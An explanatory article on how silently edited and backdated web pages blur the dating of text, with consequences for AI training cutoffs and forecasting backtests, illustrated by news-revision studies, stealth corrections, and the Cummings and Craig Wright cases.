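# Retroactively edited web pages and the dating of AI training data

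## What it means for a web page to have a date

After publishing a web page, publishers may correct mistakes, add news, replace the links around an article or move the whole site to new software. They often leave the original date at the top, so some of the text may be newer than that date. This causes problems for journalists and historians trying to establish who knew what at a given time. It also causes problems in artificial intelligence, where developers train language models (programs that learn to predict text from very large amounts of it) largely on web pages, and researchers test what those models could have predicted from the pages of an earlier year.

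A web page can contain material newer than its stated publication date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, and restricted the results to pages from January to September 2024. One result had a stated publication date of 14 January 2024 but highlighted the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced only in October. Paleka and colleagues point out that publishers update pages without changing the reported publication date. Comments, advertisements and sidebars also add present-day material to old pages, and search engines may have no reliable record of when a page first appeared. A careful reader would catch the reference to the prize. If the later material had been a vaguer sentence, such as one saying that the organisation's standing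 abroad was rising, neither a reader nor a program relying on the stated date would have had any reason for doubt.

### The dates of a page

Every passage on a page has a date of writing, and a page that several people have revised over the years may have many such dates. Readers rarely see these dates and instead see a stated date, which is the publication or update date given by the page or its metadata. Publishers print it near the headline and often repeat it in two machine-readable fields, datePublished and dateModified. According to *dateModified*, the definition of the second field at Schema.org (a shared vocabulary for labelling web content), the field holds the date of the most recent modification, and more than 10 million domains used it in July 2026. Because this date applies to the whole page, it doesn't show which words are new or whether someone corrected a comma or rewrote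 the conclusion.

Google (2019) asked publishers to show a clear date and to fill in both date fields. In its current guidance, Google adds that the dates must apply to the page itself, not to the events it describes. The date beside a search result is Google's own estimate, based on several signals because any one of them can be wrong. Web servers can also send a "Last-Modified" time with a page, but *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) describes it as highly unreliable, since many servers deliberately return recent times to attract search engines back to the site.

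The capture date is when a crawler (a program that follows links and downloads pages) or a web archive fetched and stored a copy of the page. It does not come from the publisher, and it can be long after publication. Finally, the events a page mentions have their own dates, which may be decades before anyone wrote about them.

Even the age of a whole page is hard to recover from this evidence. SalahEldeen and Nelson built a tool that combined archive captures, server headers, search-engine crawl dates, links from other pages and the first appearance of an address on Twitter or in a link-shortening service. They tested it on 1,200 pages with known creation dates. The tool produced an estimate for 75.9% of them and the correct date for about a third. The test did not cover the harder problem of determining when someone wrote a particular paragraph.

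### Two rules of inference

Two rules give firmer ground. The capture rule is that if a trustworthy capture contains a passage, the passage existed by the capture date. The event rule is that a passage which reports an event as having happened cannot be older than the event, and where it reports several, the latest one counts. Let w be the date on which someone wrote the passage, e the date of the latest event it reports, and c the date of the earliest trustworthy capture that contains it. Then:

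e ≤ w ≤ c

Archaeologists use the same reasoning when they infer that a grave cannot be older than the newest coin in it. The inequality does not use the stated dates, which are the publisher's claims and are often true. The event rule can sometimes refute those dates but cannot confirm them, because a passage that mentions nothing recent may still be recent.

The archive rule depends on the archive having recorded the right capture time and stored the complete page. The event rule applies only to text that reports an event as having happened, since a sentence about a summit planned for November may well date from October. It works best on small units of text, because an editor can insert a clause about 2023 into a paragraph whose other sentences still date from 2017.

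### A worked example

Suppose a town museum published a page about a local bridge in May 2017. The page has four short paragraphs and the line "last updated 2020". A web archive captured it in February 2024, and no earlier capture exists.

| Paragraph | Latest event reported | Earliest date of writing | Latest date of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bridge opened in 1931 and has two lanes. | Opening, 1931 | 1931 | February 2024 |
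| 2. Engineers found cracks in the east pier in 2019. | Inspection, 2019 | 2019 | February 2024 |
| 3. The town closed the bridge in June 2023, after the east pier shifted. | Closure, June 2023 | June 2023 | February 2024 |
| 4. The east pier will be the first part of the bridge to fail. | None after the opening | 1931 | February 2024 |

The 2017 date is plausible for the first paragraph, and little depends on it, though the museum could have copied the words from an old brochure. The second paragraph cannot have been part of the original page. It fits the 2020 update, but an editor could equally have added it in 2022. Neither stated date can be right for the wording of the third paragraph. Someone changed the page after June 2023 and left the update line alone. This is a silent edit, meaning a change to a published page with no notice of it on the page. Because of that edit, the update line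 is also poor evidence of when the other paragraphs were written.

The fourth paragraph is hard to date. It appears to forecast the closure six years ahead if we trust the publication date, or three years ahead if we trust the update line. But the same editor could also have written the sentence after the pier had moved. Only another capture could settle the question. If an archive had stored the page in November 2018 with the fourth paragraph in place, the paragraph would have been written by then and the forecast would be real. A 2018 capture without the paragraph would make a later date likely but would not prove it, since the author might have written the sentence elsewhere first.

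SalahEldeen and Nelson describe an automated method by Jatowt and colleagues that splits a page into parts and searches the archived versions for the first appearance of each part. Its precision depends on how often archives captured the page. The gap between a part's creation and its first capture ranges from a few hours to more than a year.

The bridge example is invented, but real pages show the same pattern. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a page with a stated last update in 2020 whose text included Finland's 2023 entry into NATO and facts from 2024. A filter that checked the stated update date would have accepted it as a page from 2020.

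Most edits are legitimate, and many improve the page. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, first published its list of North Korean missile launches in 2017 and kept adding to it. One version is marked at the top as updated on 25 April 2023, and it gives each launch its own dated row, the latest for 13 April 2023. A reader can approximate the list as it stood in 2021 by deleting the later rows, though older entries may have been corrected since. Continuous prose has no dated rows, so even one added passage can make readers lose track of which words are old. The British government adviser Dominic Cummings cited a 2019 blog post as proof of his early warnings. Online Journalism Blog's *How Wayback Machine and a sitemap file was used to factcheck Dominic Cummings* showed that the post's reference to coronaviruses was added only in spring 2020.

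### From web page to training data

Developers process web pages before training language models on them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the usual steps with figures. The developers started from 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public collection of crawled pages, up to 31 December 2024. They extracted the readable text and discarded the page code. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language then cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion, and removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion. The developers kept the most recently crawled document from each group of near-duplicates. They then deleted repeated passages, sorted the remaining text by topic and quality, and mixed it with academic papers, code and encyclopedia articles. The model trained on the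 resulting 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), about three quarters of them from web pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same steps for Common Crawl data up to October 2025. Anthropic (2026) discloses far less about its Claude models, but says that their training data includes public internet text and that its cleaning methods include deduplication and classification.

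A model's training cutoff is the date on which its training data ends, according to its developer, but some parts of the data may end earlier. In the Olmo 3 data, the web pages run to the end of 2024, while the copy of Wikipedia stops in March 2023 and a collection of mathematical web pages stops in September 2024. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public information through July 2025, but that its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. Anthropic's *Models overview* makes the same distinction for the company's autumn 2026 models.

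Under the capture rule, a crawl that ended on 31 December 2024 contains no words from 2025. A cutoff is therefore a useful outer limit if the developer states it correctly and adds nothing later. It does not date the text within the collection, where a page dated 2017 may contain text from any year up to 2024. The outer limit can also be inexact. Paleka and colleagues note that a cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, while data on users' preferences, collected later, contains traces of newer events. They also tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a declared cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave 15 November as the date on which Presidents Biden and Xi met. They did not count this as proof, because in October newspapers had discussed a possible meeting, and the model could have guessed the day.

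*WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting systems, treats a model's cutoff as a coarse proxy for what the model has absorbed. *OracleProto* (2026) adds that a model's effective cutoff, the date of the source versions that its knowledge matches best, can vary from one source or topic to another.

### Tests set in the past

Many studies need to reconstruct what a person or a model could have known at some earlier date, called the as-of date. In a backtest, a forecaster answers questions about past events as if their outcomes were still unknown. The researcher picks an as-of date, allows only information from before it, and scores the answers against what happened. The alternative is to ask about the real future and wait, which Paleka and colleagues regard as the better test but which can take months or years.

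Temporal leakage occurs when information from after an as-of date or cutoff reaches a model that is not supposed to have it. Any such leakage makes a backtest unsound. The model may have been trained on the information, or a search during the test may return an edited page that contains it. Financial researchers knew about the problem well before language models existed. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues cite a finding that many data services no longer report the original figures. Backtesting a trading strategy on "1999" data from such a service therefore means using numbers that no investor had in 1999.

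The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. A forecaster who has read the outcome on an edited page can answer 99% and score 0.0001, so a few leaked answers can lower an average considerably. Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Paleka and colleagues calculate that when events happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who always answers 5% can expect a score of 0.0475 without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

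Some studies measure how well a language model predicts a given text instead of asking it for forecasts. They use bits per byte, which adjusts for the text's length; higher scores mean worse predictions. *Parameter Golf* (2026) defines it as the sum of the negative base-2 logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens, divided by the number of bytes in the text (roughly one per character in plain English). If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens that together take up 12 bytes, the sum is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. A small baseline model in the same paper scored about 1.22.

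Dividing by bytes should make models comparable even when they tokenize text differently, and *Parameter Golf* calls the measure independent of the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes this because the tokenizer affects both the number of tokens per byte and the number of bits per token, and even untrained models score differently. The objection matters most when a study ranks different models, and less when one model reads two versions of the same page.

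## How web pages change after publication, and how often

Publishers change pages for many reasons, and the reason often determines how much of the change a reader can see. A crawler records even less evidence of the change, because it stores only what the server sends on one day. That copy can mix old and new text, and only a notice or a date in the text can show which is which.

### How pages change

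Some pages never reach a final version. Volunteers rewrite Wikipedia articles continuously, and *WikiSTAR* (2026), which presents a tool for tracking scientific changes in them, counts more than 18,000 section edits to the article on AI alone. Most such edits rephrase or reformat text, and only a small fraction are scientifically significant. Wikipedia lists every edit in a public revision history, but this history is on separate pages, so a crawler that fetches only the article gets the current wording.

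Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, also changes. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared the November 2025 and September 2026 versions of 69 of its articles. Overall, their length and citation density changed little, though some articles were substantially revised. The paper itself has also changed since its stated year of 2025, because by the event rule its passage about September 2026 must come from a later revision.

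Disclosed corrections are easier to handle because a crawler stores the correction notice along with the corrected text, and the notice states what was wrong and often when the newsroom fixed it. In *NewsEdits*, Spangher, Ren and colleagues (2022) found 14,301 such notices by searching the sentences that news outlets had added to articles after publication. In one, dated 7 March 2012, the outlet withdrew a statement about the speed of a car in a crash. A notice does not cover other edits to the same article.

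Silent edits carry no such notice. *Academ-AI* (2024), which documents undisclosed uses of AI in academic publishing, describes several papers that contained the phrase "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, which authors had evidently pasted in with the chatbot's text. In one paper the phrase disappeared between 27 July and 19 September 2023, and the publisher issued no formal correction. Crawls from before and after the edit would contain different texts of the same article. In another case the phrase was replaced by a statement that the author had used AI only for proofreading, and by November 2024 that statement had also been removed. A third publisher disclosed "minor changes" without saying what they were, which hardly helps anyone trying to date a sentence.

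A hindsight annotation is material that someone adds to an older text in light of later events. It may be a new introduction, an update at the foot of the page or a sentence of context in the middle. Careful authors date these additions, but Dominic Cummings did not do so in his 2019 blog post. Even when a note is clearly separate on the page, a crawl may lose the distinction if only a coloured box or italic type sets it apart from the older text.

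Site software also changes pages without an editor, refreshing related-story boxes, advertisements and lists of popular articles, usually without changing the stated date. How much of this content a crawler receives depends on how it fetches the page. For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched thousands of pages twice in October 2026, once as a plain download and once in a browser that ran the page's scripts. Where both attempts returned real content, the plain download kept a median of 98.5% of the sentences and numerical facts in the browser's version, but 17.3% of pages lost more than a tenth. A crawler's copy may therefore lack a box that a script fills in, but if the server writes the box into the page, the copy will include headlines from the day of the crawl.

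### Dates renewed for search engines

Sometimes a page's date changes without any change to its text. Site owners have a commercial reason to want a recent date beside their search results. A guide from Search Engine Land, a trade publication for search marketing, says these dates signal freshness and affect whether people click on a result. The guide also promotes a marketing product, so it is better evidence of what marketers believe than of how Google ranks pages.

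Google has tried to discourage false dates. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Date Bylines In Search Results Snippets Penalty* (2017), Google's Gary Illyes warned that a site that faked its dates to look more recent could lose its date display in search results. Google also requires news pages to show a date and time between the headline and the text, and does not accept machine-readable fields alone.

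Google also suggests that publishers consider removing some or all of the other dates on a page if its search engine keeps picking the wrong one. A publisher who does so might delete the original publication date or the dates of individual updates, which a reader would later need to reconstruct the page's history.

Dates can also change when no one intends to deceive. Search Engine Land describes sites where the modification date in the sitemap, a file that lists pages for search engines, changes every time someone fixes a typo, and where the sitemap date, the visible date and the machine-readable date all differ. A crawler that reads these fields will find old text with a new date. This error causes a researcher who wants only text from before 2020 to exclude pages that qualify, whereas a silent edit causes them to include newer text. Neither Google nor the trade press reports how often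 this happens.

### Four separate rates

The published figures need careful reading because a page can change in several ways, as the museum's page about the bridge shows. The museum could delete the page. The site's software could replace a list of nearby attractions without changing the account of the bridge. An editor could add the June 2023 closure, which would change the facts on the page. After the closure, the editor could also add that the east pier will be the first part to fail, which would present hindsight as a prediction.

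Most pages that change don't gain hindsight, which is the kind of change that matters most to a test of foresight. A figure for all changes is therefore at best an upper bound on the changes that add hindsight, and it may be well above the true number.

### Pages that disappear

For the Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) sampled web pages that had existed at some point between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023 a quarter of them were inaccessible, as were 38% of those that had existed in 2013. Most of the inaccessible pages had been on sites that still worked.

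The study counted a page as inaccessible only if the server returned an error code. Zhang notes that the Pew researchers called this definition conservative. Servers do not always return an error code for a missing page. When Zhang requested invented addresses on about 1,500 sites, 13.1% of the sites that answered sent a success code, often with a homepage or a generic error page. The study would count a deleted page on one of those sites as accessible.

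Pew also counted pages that were still online but contained broken links. According to the ISSN International Centre (2024), Pew found broken links on 21% of government pages, on 23% of news pages and in the references of 54% of Wikipedia pages.

*The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web*, an earlier study from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published in 2021, examined the links in New York Times articles from 1996 to mid-2019. A quarter of the "deep" links, those to a particular page instead of a homepage, no longer worked. Among links from 2018, 6% were dead, compared with 43% from 2008 and 72% from 1998, according to Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*. The study distinguishes this loss from content drift, which it defines as the often unannounced retraction, addition or replacement of material at an address.

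*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) gives a much higher figure for German university websites. It compared 15 crawls made between December 2013 and December 2021 and estimated that about 27% of addresses turned over each year. The estimate depends on a statistical model because each crawl captured only about 46% of the pages it could have reached, so an address missing from one crawl might still have been online. Pew looked for error codes in a sample of the wider web, so the two figures measure different things.

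Freilich, Price and Kesselheim (2025) found in *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, removed 203 databases between 21 January and 11 February 2025. Counts of lost federal data vary with the definition of a lost dataset. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* describes a tracker that includes only structured numerical datasets that agencies will not collect again. It lists dozens of datasets, fewer than other reports do.

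The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* estimates that the Wayback Machine has preserved roughly 15% of the pages that Pew's study would otherwise count as dead. A deleted page cannot gain new text, so none of these rates measures how often new text appears under old dates.

### News articles

The best revision data is for news. In 2022, Spangher and colleagues published a collection of 1.2 million articles in 4.6 million versions, covering 22 British, American and Canadian media outlets between 2006 and 2021. The versions came from NewsSniffer and DiffEngine, two services that monitor news sites. The median article had two updates, but outlets differed widely, with about 1.6 versions per article for the Telegraph and more than nine for the Toronto Star.

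The researchers matched the sentences of each version with those of the next. Across the collection, newsrooms edited 17.6% of sentences, added 6.8% and deleted 3.6%. These figures cover any change of wording. In a sample of about two million version pairs, 17% had a changed headline. The first updates to an article changed the most, editing roughly 20% of sentences and adding 10%. Later updates typically added about 5% and deleted about 5%.

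The time between versions matters as much as their number. The median gap was under two hours at the outlets that update fastest and 21 days for a group of tabloids and magazines. If a newspaper rewrites a story three times in one afternoon, the stated date is still right to the day, and the edits don't affect a researcher whose as-of date is in a different month. Late edits cause the problems, and the median reveals little about them, since an outlet that makes most of its changes within hours may still revise a few articles years later.

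In *NewsEdits 2.0*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how many edits change facts. They hired journalists to label 9,200 pairs of sentences by the purpose of the edit, then trained a model on their labels and applied it to the whole collection. One factual update replaced a report that the White House "is on lockdown" with one that the lockdown had lasted about an hour. The model classified about 30% of added sentences as factual updates, along with 9% of edits to existing sentences and 6% of deletions. Most of the rest were changes of style, background or analysis.

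These shares are rough. On factual edits, the best version of the model had an F1 score of 59.4 out of 100, a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. A separate breakdown by newspaper section gives lower factual shares, from 1.6% in business to 5.9% in politics. The 2022 study instead used software that extracts events from sentences. It found events in 43.5% of edited sentence pairs, and the events differed between versions in 37.1% of those pairs, or about 16% of edited sentences. All these methods suggest that factual changes are a minority of edits to existing sentences, but their estimates of the share differ.

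Whether a sentence gets updated also depends on its content. In a manual check of 100 sentences, half of those that received a factual update described a recent event. Only 2% of the updated sentences contained opinion or analysis, compared with 39% of the others. Newsrooms evidently update reported events more readily than the judgements around them, so an old prediction may survive word for word in an article that now also reports the outcome.

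### Pages cited by other works

The best-known measurement of how pages cited by scholars change is ten years old. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) tested whether web pages still had the content that authors had cited. For each page, they looked for one archived copy from before the citing article appeared and another from after it. If the two copies had the same text, they treated it as a representative snapshot of what the author had seen. They then compared the snapshot with the live page, using the same measures of textual similarity as for the two copies, according to a summary on an LSE blog.

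According to results quoted in *Reference rot is worse than you think* (2016), 184,065 of the 241,091 references that Jones and colleagues could compare had drifted (76.35%). The true rate could be higher, because their method favoured stable pages. They found representative snapshots for only about 30% of all references. Among references with an archived copy on each side of publication, they excluded 51.63% because the page had already changed between the two copies.

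The test measured whether a page's text had changed at all, not whether the change affected the reason for the citation, so a new menu or a revised address could count as drift.

In a later study of doctoral theses, Massicotte and Botter found less drift. According to *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026), they found that 23% of references were dead and about 50% had drifted.

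The newest figure is far lower. In October 2026, Zhang fetched the cited pages for 6,156 claim-page pairs from ExpertQA, a set of expert-checked answers, to measure how often the address still worked but the content apparently no longer matched the evidence for the claim. This drift rate was 21.9% when Zhang treated every successful response as the page itself, and 5.8% when Zhang excluded responses without usable content. Many of the excluded responses were bot checks, error pages and empty frames that a script should have filled, so the original page may have been unchanged.

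Such failures are common. Across all the pages that Zhang fetched, a language model labeled 20.9% of successful plain downloads as lacking the main content. A review of 300 responses suggested that the model was somewhat too strict, and lowered the estimate for the test pages from 25.5% to 20.0%. The problem may also affect older drift studies, although bot checks may have been rarer then. In any case, the 76% and 5.8% figures are compatible, because Jones and colleagues measured changes in text, while Zhang measured the loss of particular evidence.

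### Scientific papers

Journals are supposed to attach a formal notice when they change a published article. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) reports 131 articles, published between 2005 and 2024, with stealth corrections, defined as at least one change after publication without a correction note or any other sign that the article has changed. The researchers found them through their own checks, the review site PubPeer and the social media accounts of people who investigate research misconduct.

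The 131 articles are a list of known cases and cannot be used to calculate how often articles change. Retraction Watch's *'Stealth corrections'* (2024) reports that 76 of them came from one journal, the Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology. René Aquarius told Retraction Watch that the scale of the problem was unclear because detecting a change requires copies from before and after it.

*Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026) added 32 cases, bringing the total to 163. The increase does not show that the practice is growing, because half of the new cases had been on PubPeer since August 2024, too late to be included in the first paper.

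Eight of the 32 cases involved the article's figures, data or text. In three of these, Elsevier replaced images without a notice, and the journals retracted the articles 4 to 12 months after someone noticed the change. Nineteen cases, all at the publisher MDPI, involved the record of the editorial process. MDPI had moved 16 articles out of special issues whose editor was also an author of the article. Aquarius and colleagues argue that this lowered the share of editors' own papers in those issues, which a directory of journals limits to 25%. MDPI disputes that removing an article from a special issue's web page is a stealth correction.

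An article that only gets a new journal section still has scientific content as old as its stated date, but one that gets a new image does not. The Association for Computing Machinery made larger changes to three introductions to conference proceedings. It removed references from them and heavily altered the text of one, after problems with the conferences' peer review came to light. A reader would take the altered introductions for what the conference chair wrote at the time.

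### Government data and company policies

*Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), a short article in the Lancet, examined health datasets from several US agencies between 20 January and 25 March 2025. On 5 March 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs renamed a column from "gender" to "sex" in one of these datasets, which covers veterans' use of health care in 2021. The department had not changed the dataset since publishing it in 2022, and the official change log was still empty on 1 May.

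*July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025) quotes the main results of a manual comparison of 232 datasets with copies in the Internet Archive. Of these datasets, 114 (49%) had been substantially altered, and 106 of those changes replaced "gender" with "sex". Only 15 of the 114 altered datasets carried a log entry or other sign of the change, so 87% of the alterations were silent.

The 49% applies to the 232 datasets studied, not to federal health data as a whole. Euronews (2025) describes these as datasets that the agencies edited in those weeks, and the method required an archived copy of each. The period was also unusual because it followed a presidential directive to use the word "sex". The researchers compared words and did not check whether any numbers had changed. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*,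 the new wording made the descriptions more consistent in a quarter of the altered datasets, because the agency had already used both terms for the same data. In others the change could mislead, since a column of answers to a question about gender now appears to record sex.

Companies also revise documents that outsiders rely on. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, in which the companies say how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. The study traced individual commitments through successive versions and checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision. Eight revisions came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 30% of these changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment or its general subject but not what had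 changed or in which direction.

Google DeepMind, for example, replaced a threshold that referred to progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate with one that referred only to "historical rates". The accounts omitted or incompletely described 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

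Most of these revisions had new version labels, so readers could tell that the document had changed. In nine other cases the developer silently replaced a file at the same address or under the same version label, without a new identifier. In those cases, a citation to the document by name and version would not show which text its author had read. Zhu judged two of the nine replacements to be material.

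### Added hindsight

None of these studies measures how often edits add hindsight about a past claim to a page. In *NewsEdits 2.0*, the closest category is "narrative", which covers background, analysis and anecdotes and includes about 70% of added sentences. Some of this material reflects knowledge of how events turned out, but much of it, such as a paragraph on a politician's career, could have been in the article from the start. The labels do not separate the two.

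Two other lines of research partly address how often pages change after publication. Studies of hindsight bias in Wikipedia compare articles from before and after an event, but they cover only selected events on one site. El Lahib and colleagues counted search results that contained information from after a chosen date. Their figure depends on the questions and on the search engine's ranking, so it is not a rate for web pages in general.

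A direct measurement would have to start with pages that made checkable predictions. For each page, researchers would need one capture from before the outcome and one from after, and someone would have to judge whether any added text made the original prediction look better or worse. The archives probably hold enough captures of major news sites for such a study. Personal blogs would be harder to study because archives capture many of them only rarely.

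## How an edited page can make a prediction look prescient

Journalists and courts have examined a few edited or backdated texts closely enough to show how hindsight can pass for foresight.

### The Cummings blog post

Dominic Cummings, later the chief adviser to the British prime minister, published a blog post about pandemics on 4 March 2019. The post quoted a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article reporting that secure biological laboratories routinely make errors that could cause a global pandemic. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine first captured the post on 31 March 2019. Online Journalism Blog searched a capture from October 2019 for the word "coronavirus" and did not find it.

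The post changed in April 2020, during Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown. The Conversation (2020) compared captures from 11 and 15 April and found a new passage in the second. The site's sitemap listed the page's last modification as 14 April at 20:55 UTC, or 21:55 in London. The captures place the new passage within a four-day window, and the sitemap suggests when in that window it was added, although it doesn't show what changed.

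On 25 May Cummings held a press conference to explain why he had driven 260 miles during the lockdown. He also said, "Last year I wrote about the possible threat of coronaviruses." Manavis (2020) reports in *Dominic Cummings edited an old blog to add a reference to coronaviruses* that Downing Street confirmed the edit the next day.

A hasty check would have supported him. The post was dated 2019, an archive had captured it within four weeks of that date, and the live page mentioned a coronavirus. A reader could find the problem only by opening an early capture and looking for the passage.

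The event rule would not have helped, because everything the added passage describes happened well before 2019. The passage, which appears in Full Fact's *A 2019 Dominic Cummings blog post was recently edited* (2020), is a further quotation from the Bulletin article. It describes a US Defense Department laboratory that accidentally sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years, and two researchers in China whose exposure to badly prepared samples of the SARS coronavirus led to several infections and a death in 2004. The wording was also older than the post. Only the choice to quote that part of the article dated from April 2020, when the danger of coronaviruses was widely known.

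Cummings had a partial defence. An unnamed Downing Street source told the BBC's Faisal Islam that the original post had linked to the article, that the article discussed coronaviruses, and that the new passage came from it. Full Fact adds that the older version of the post already quoted other parts of the article. The post therefore did warn in 2019 that laboratory accidents could start a pandemic, which gives some support to his broader claim to have warned of pandemics. It does not support the specific claim, because the parts he quoted were not the ones that mentioned coronaviruses.

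The evidence doesn't show why he made the edit, which came six weeks before the press conference. Anyone who opened the post to check his statement would have found the coronavirus passage under a 2019 date. A line saying "quotation added in April 2020" would have made clear that the passage was added later, and he could still have pointed truthfully to the link.

### Backdated evidence about Bitcoin's creator

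Cummings added a passage to a post that was otherwise as old as it appeared. Much more of the record was false in the case of Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist. In December 2015, the magazines Wired and Gizmodo suggested that Wright might be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of the digital currency Bitcoin. Satoshi published the paper describing Bitcoin on 31 October 2008 and released the software in January 2009, so any reference to the project from before the paper would suggest inside knowledge.

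According to Reason, Wired had found a post on Wright's blog, apparently from August 2008, that mentioned plans for a "cryptocurrency paper". Another post, dated 1 November 2008, contained a PGP key for an email address very similar to one of Satoshi's. People can use such a key to encrypt messages to its owner or check the owner's signature. A third post mentioned Bitcoin's beta launch.

Gwern Branwen, who worked on the Wired article, checked older copies of the posts stored by Google Reader, a service for following blogs. Vice's *Satoshi's PGP Keys Are Probably Backdated and Point to a Hoax* reports that the key was not in the post in 2013. Wired also compared archived versions and concluded that Wright had edited all three posts to insert evidence of a history with Bitcoin. The Next Web's *The search for the godfather of bitcoin* quotes Wired's finding that the key and the reference to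 the paper both appeared only after 2013.

Both magazines had disclosed these doubts in their original stories. Gizmodo's editor, Katie Drummond, told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that someone might even have backdated the posts. She thought they could be part of an elaborate hoax, or a sign that some part of Wright wanted to be found. By 13 December, Fortune (2015) was calling the posts counterfeit.

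The old copies prove less here than in the Cummings case. They show that someone added the key to the page at least four years after the post's stated date, but a copy from 2013 cannot show what the post said in 2008, or whether it existed then.

Wright later claimed publicly that he was Satoshi. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA) asked the High Court of England and Wales to rule that he was not, and the judge did. In about forty sections of an appendix to the judgment, *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024), he upheld every allegation of forgery and held Wright responsible for all the forgeries. They include a backdated PDF of the Bitcoin paper and a copy of a computer drive that Wright presented as a time capsule from October 2007. They do not include the three blog posts, so the case against those still depends on the journalists' comparisons.

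The main judgment, *COPA v Wright Judgment* (Mellor, 2024), contains several examples of the event rule. Wright gave the Australian tax office invoices dated before the authorities had issued the business number printed on them. He later admitted backdating them. Bitcoin developers whom Wright was suing pointed out that some of his supposedly pre-2009 documents used concepts introduced only in 2011 or later. A forger working from memory can easily forget when a term came into use.

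Mellor also considered gaps in the genuine record. Wright posted 269 blog articles in 2008, yet the court saw no evidence that he was working on digital cash at the time. His first public reference to Bitcoin came on 28 July 2011, in a comment under an article he had written about WikiLeaks and PayPal. Soon afterwards he suggested "Bit Coin", as he wrote it, as a way to pay WikiLeaks, although Satoshi had publicly asked WikiLeaks not to use it. Mellor concluded that Wright had no significant familiarity with Bitcoin in July 2011 and had probably learned about it later from public material.

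This explains why unpublished documents damaged Wright's account so badly. He said an earlier proposal called b-money had profoundly influenced him. But Adam Back, a cryptographer whose work the Bitcoin paper cites, produced emails from August 2008 showing that Satoshi had not known of b-money until Back mentioned it. The emails had never been public, so Wright could not have fitted his story to them.

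Wright also made the opposite mistake with dates, treating genuine evidence as too recent. He had failed to sign a message with Satoshi's known PGP key, which was different from the one on Wright's blog. In a 2021 interview he pointed to an archived copy of Satoshi's key from February 2011 and said that the first version dated from after he had left the project. But the capture showed only that the key existed by then. An expert witness found a creation date of 30 October 2008 in the key and the same upload date in the archived server data. Internal dates can be false, as the rest of the case shows, but Satoshi had also emailed the identical key to another developer in December 2010, so it could not have been created in 2011.

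### Deleting the failures

A forecaster can also create a false record by deleting failed predictions, without editing or backdating anything. Suppose an account posts 100 predictions in January, each of a different event with a 1% chance of happening. If the events are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the end of the year, the owner deletes the failures. Readers then find one correct prediction of an unlikely event, with its true date and original wording. An early capture of that post would confirm only that it is authentic.

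Deleting failed forecasts also improves a forecaster's average score. If an account makes 50 forecasts at 80% and half the events happen, its Brier score is 0.34, worse than if it had answered 50% every time. After the owner deletes the 25 failures, the score on the remaining posts is 0.04, and a reader can't tell from those posts that the others existed.

People can produce the same effect without deleting anything, by sharing only the successful prediction. Wright's lawyers did something similar when they presented his earlier security work as a series of steps towards Bitcoin. Mellor observed that, with hindsight, it is "relatively easy to reach back into prior projects" for elements that resemble a later invention. This would have been true even if every document about those projects had been genuine.

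To judge such a record, a reader needs to know how many predictions the account made. A capture of the whole account from before the outcomes might show this. A forecaster can also establish the number by publicly committing to a complete list in advance.

### How much a surviving passage proves

A short calculation shows how far a reader should trust an apparently prescient passage. Let f be the prior chance that the author foresaw the event, meaning the chance a reader would have given before seeing the passage. Let e be the chance that the passage would be on the page now if the author had not foreseen the event. As a simplification, assume that a true prediction would still be on the page. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that the author foresaw the event, given that the passage is there:

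f / (f + (1 − f)e)

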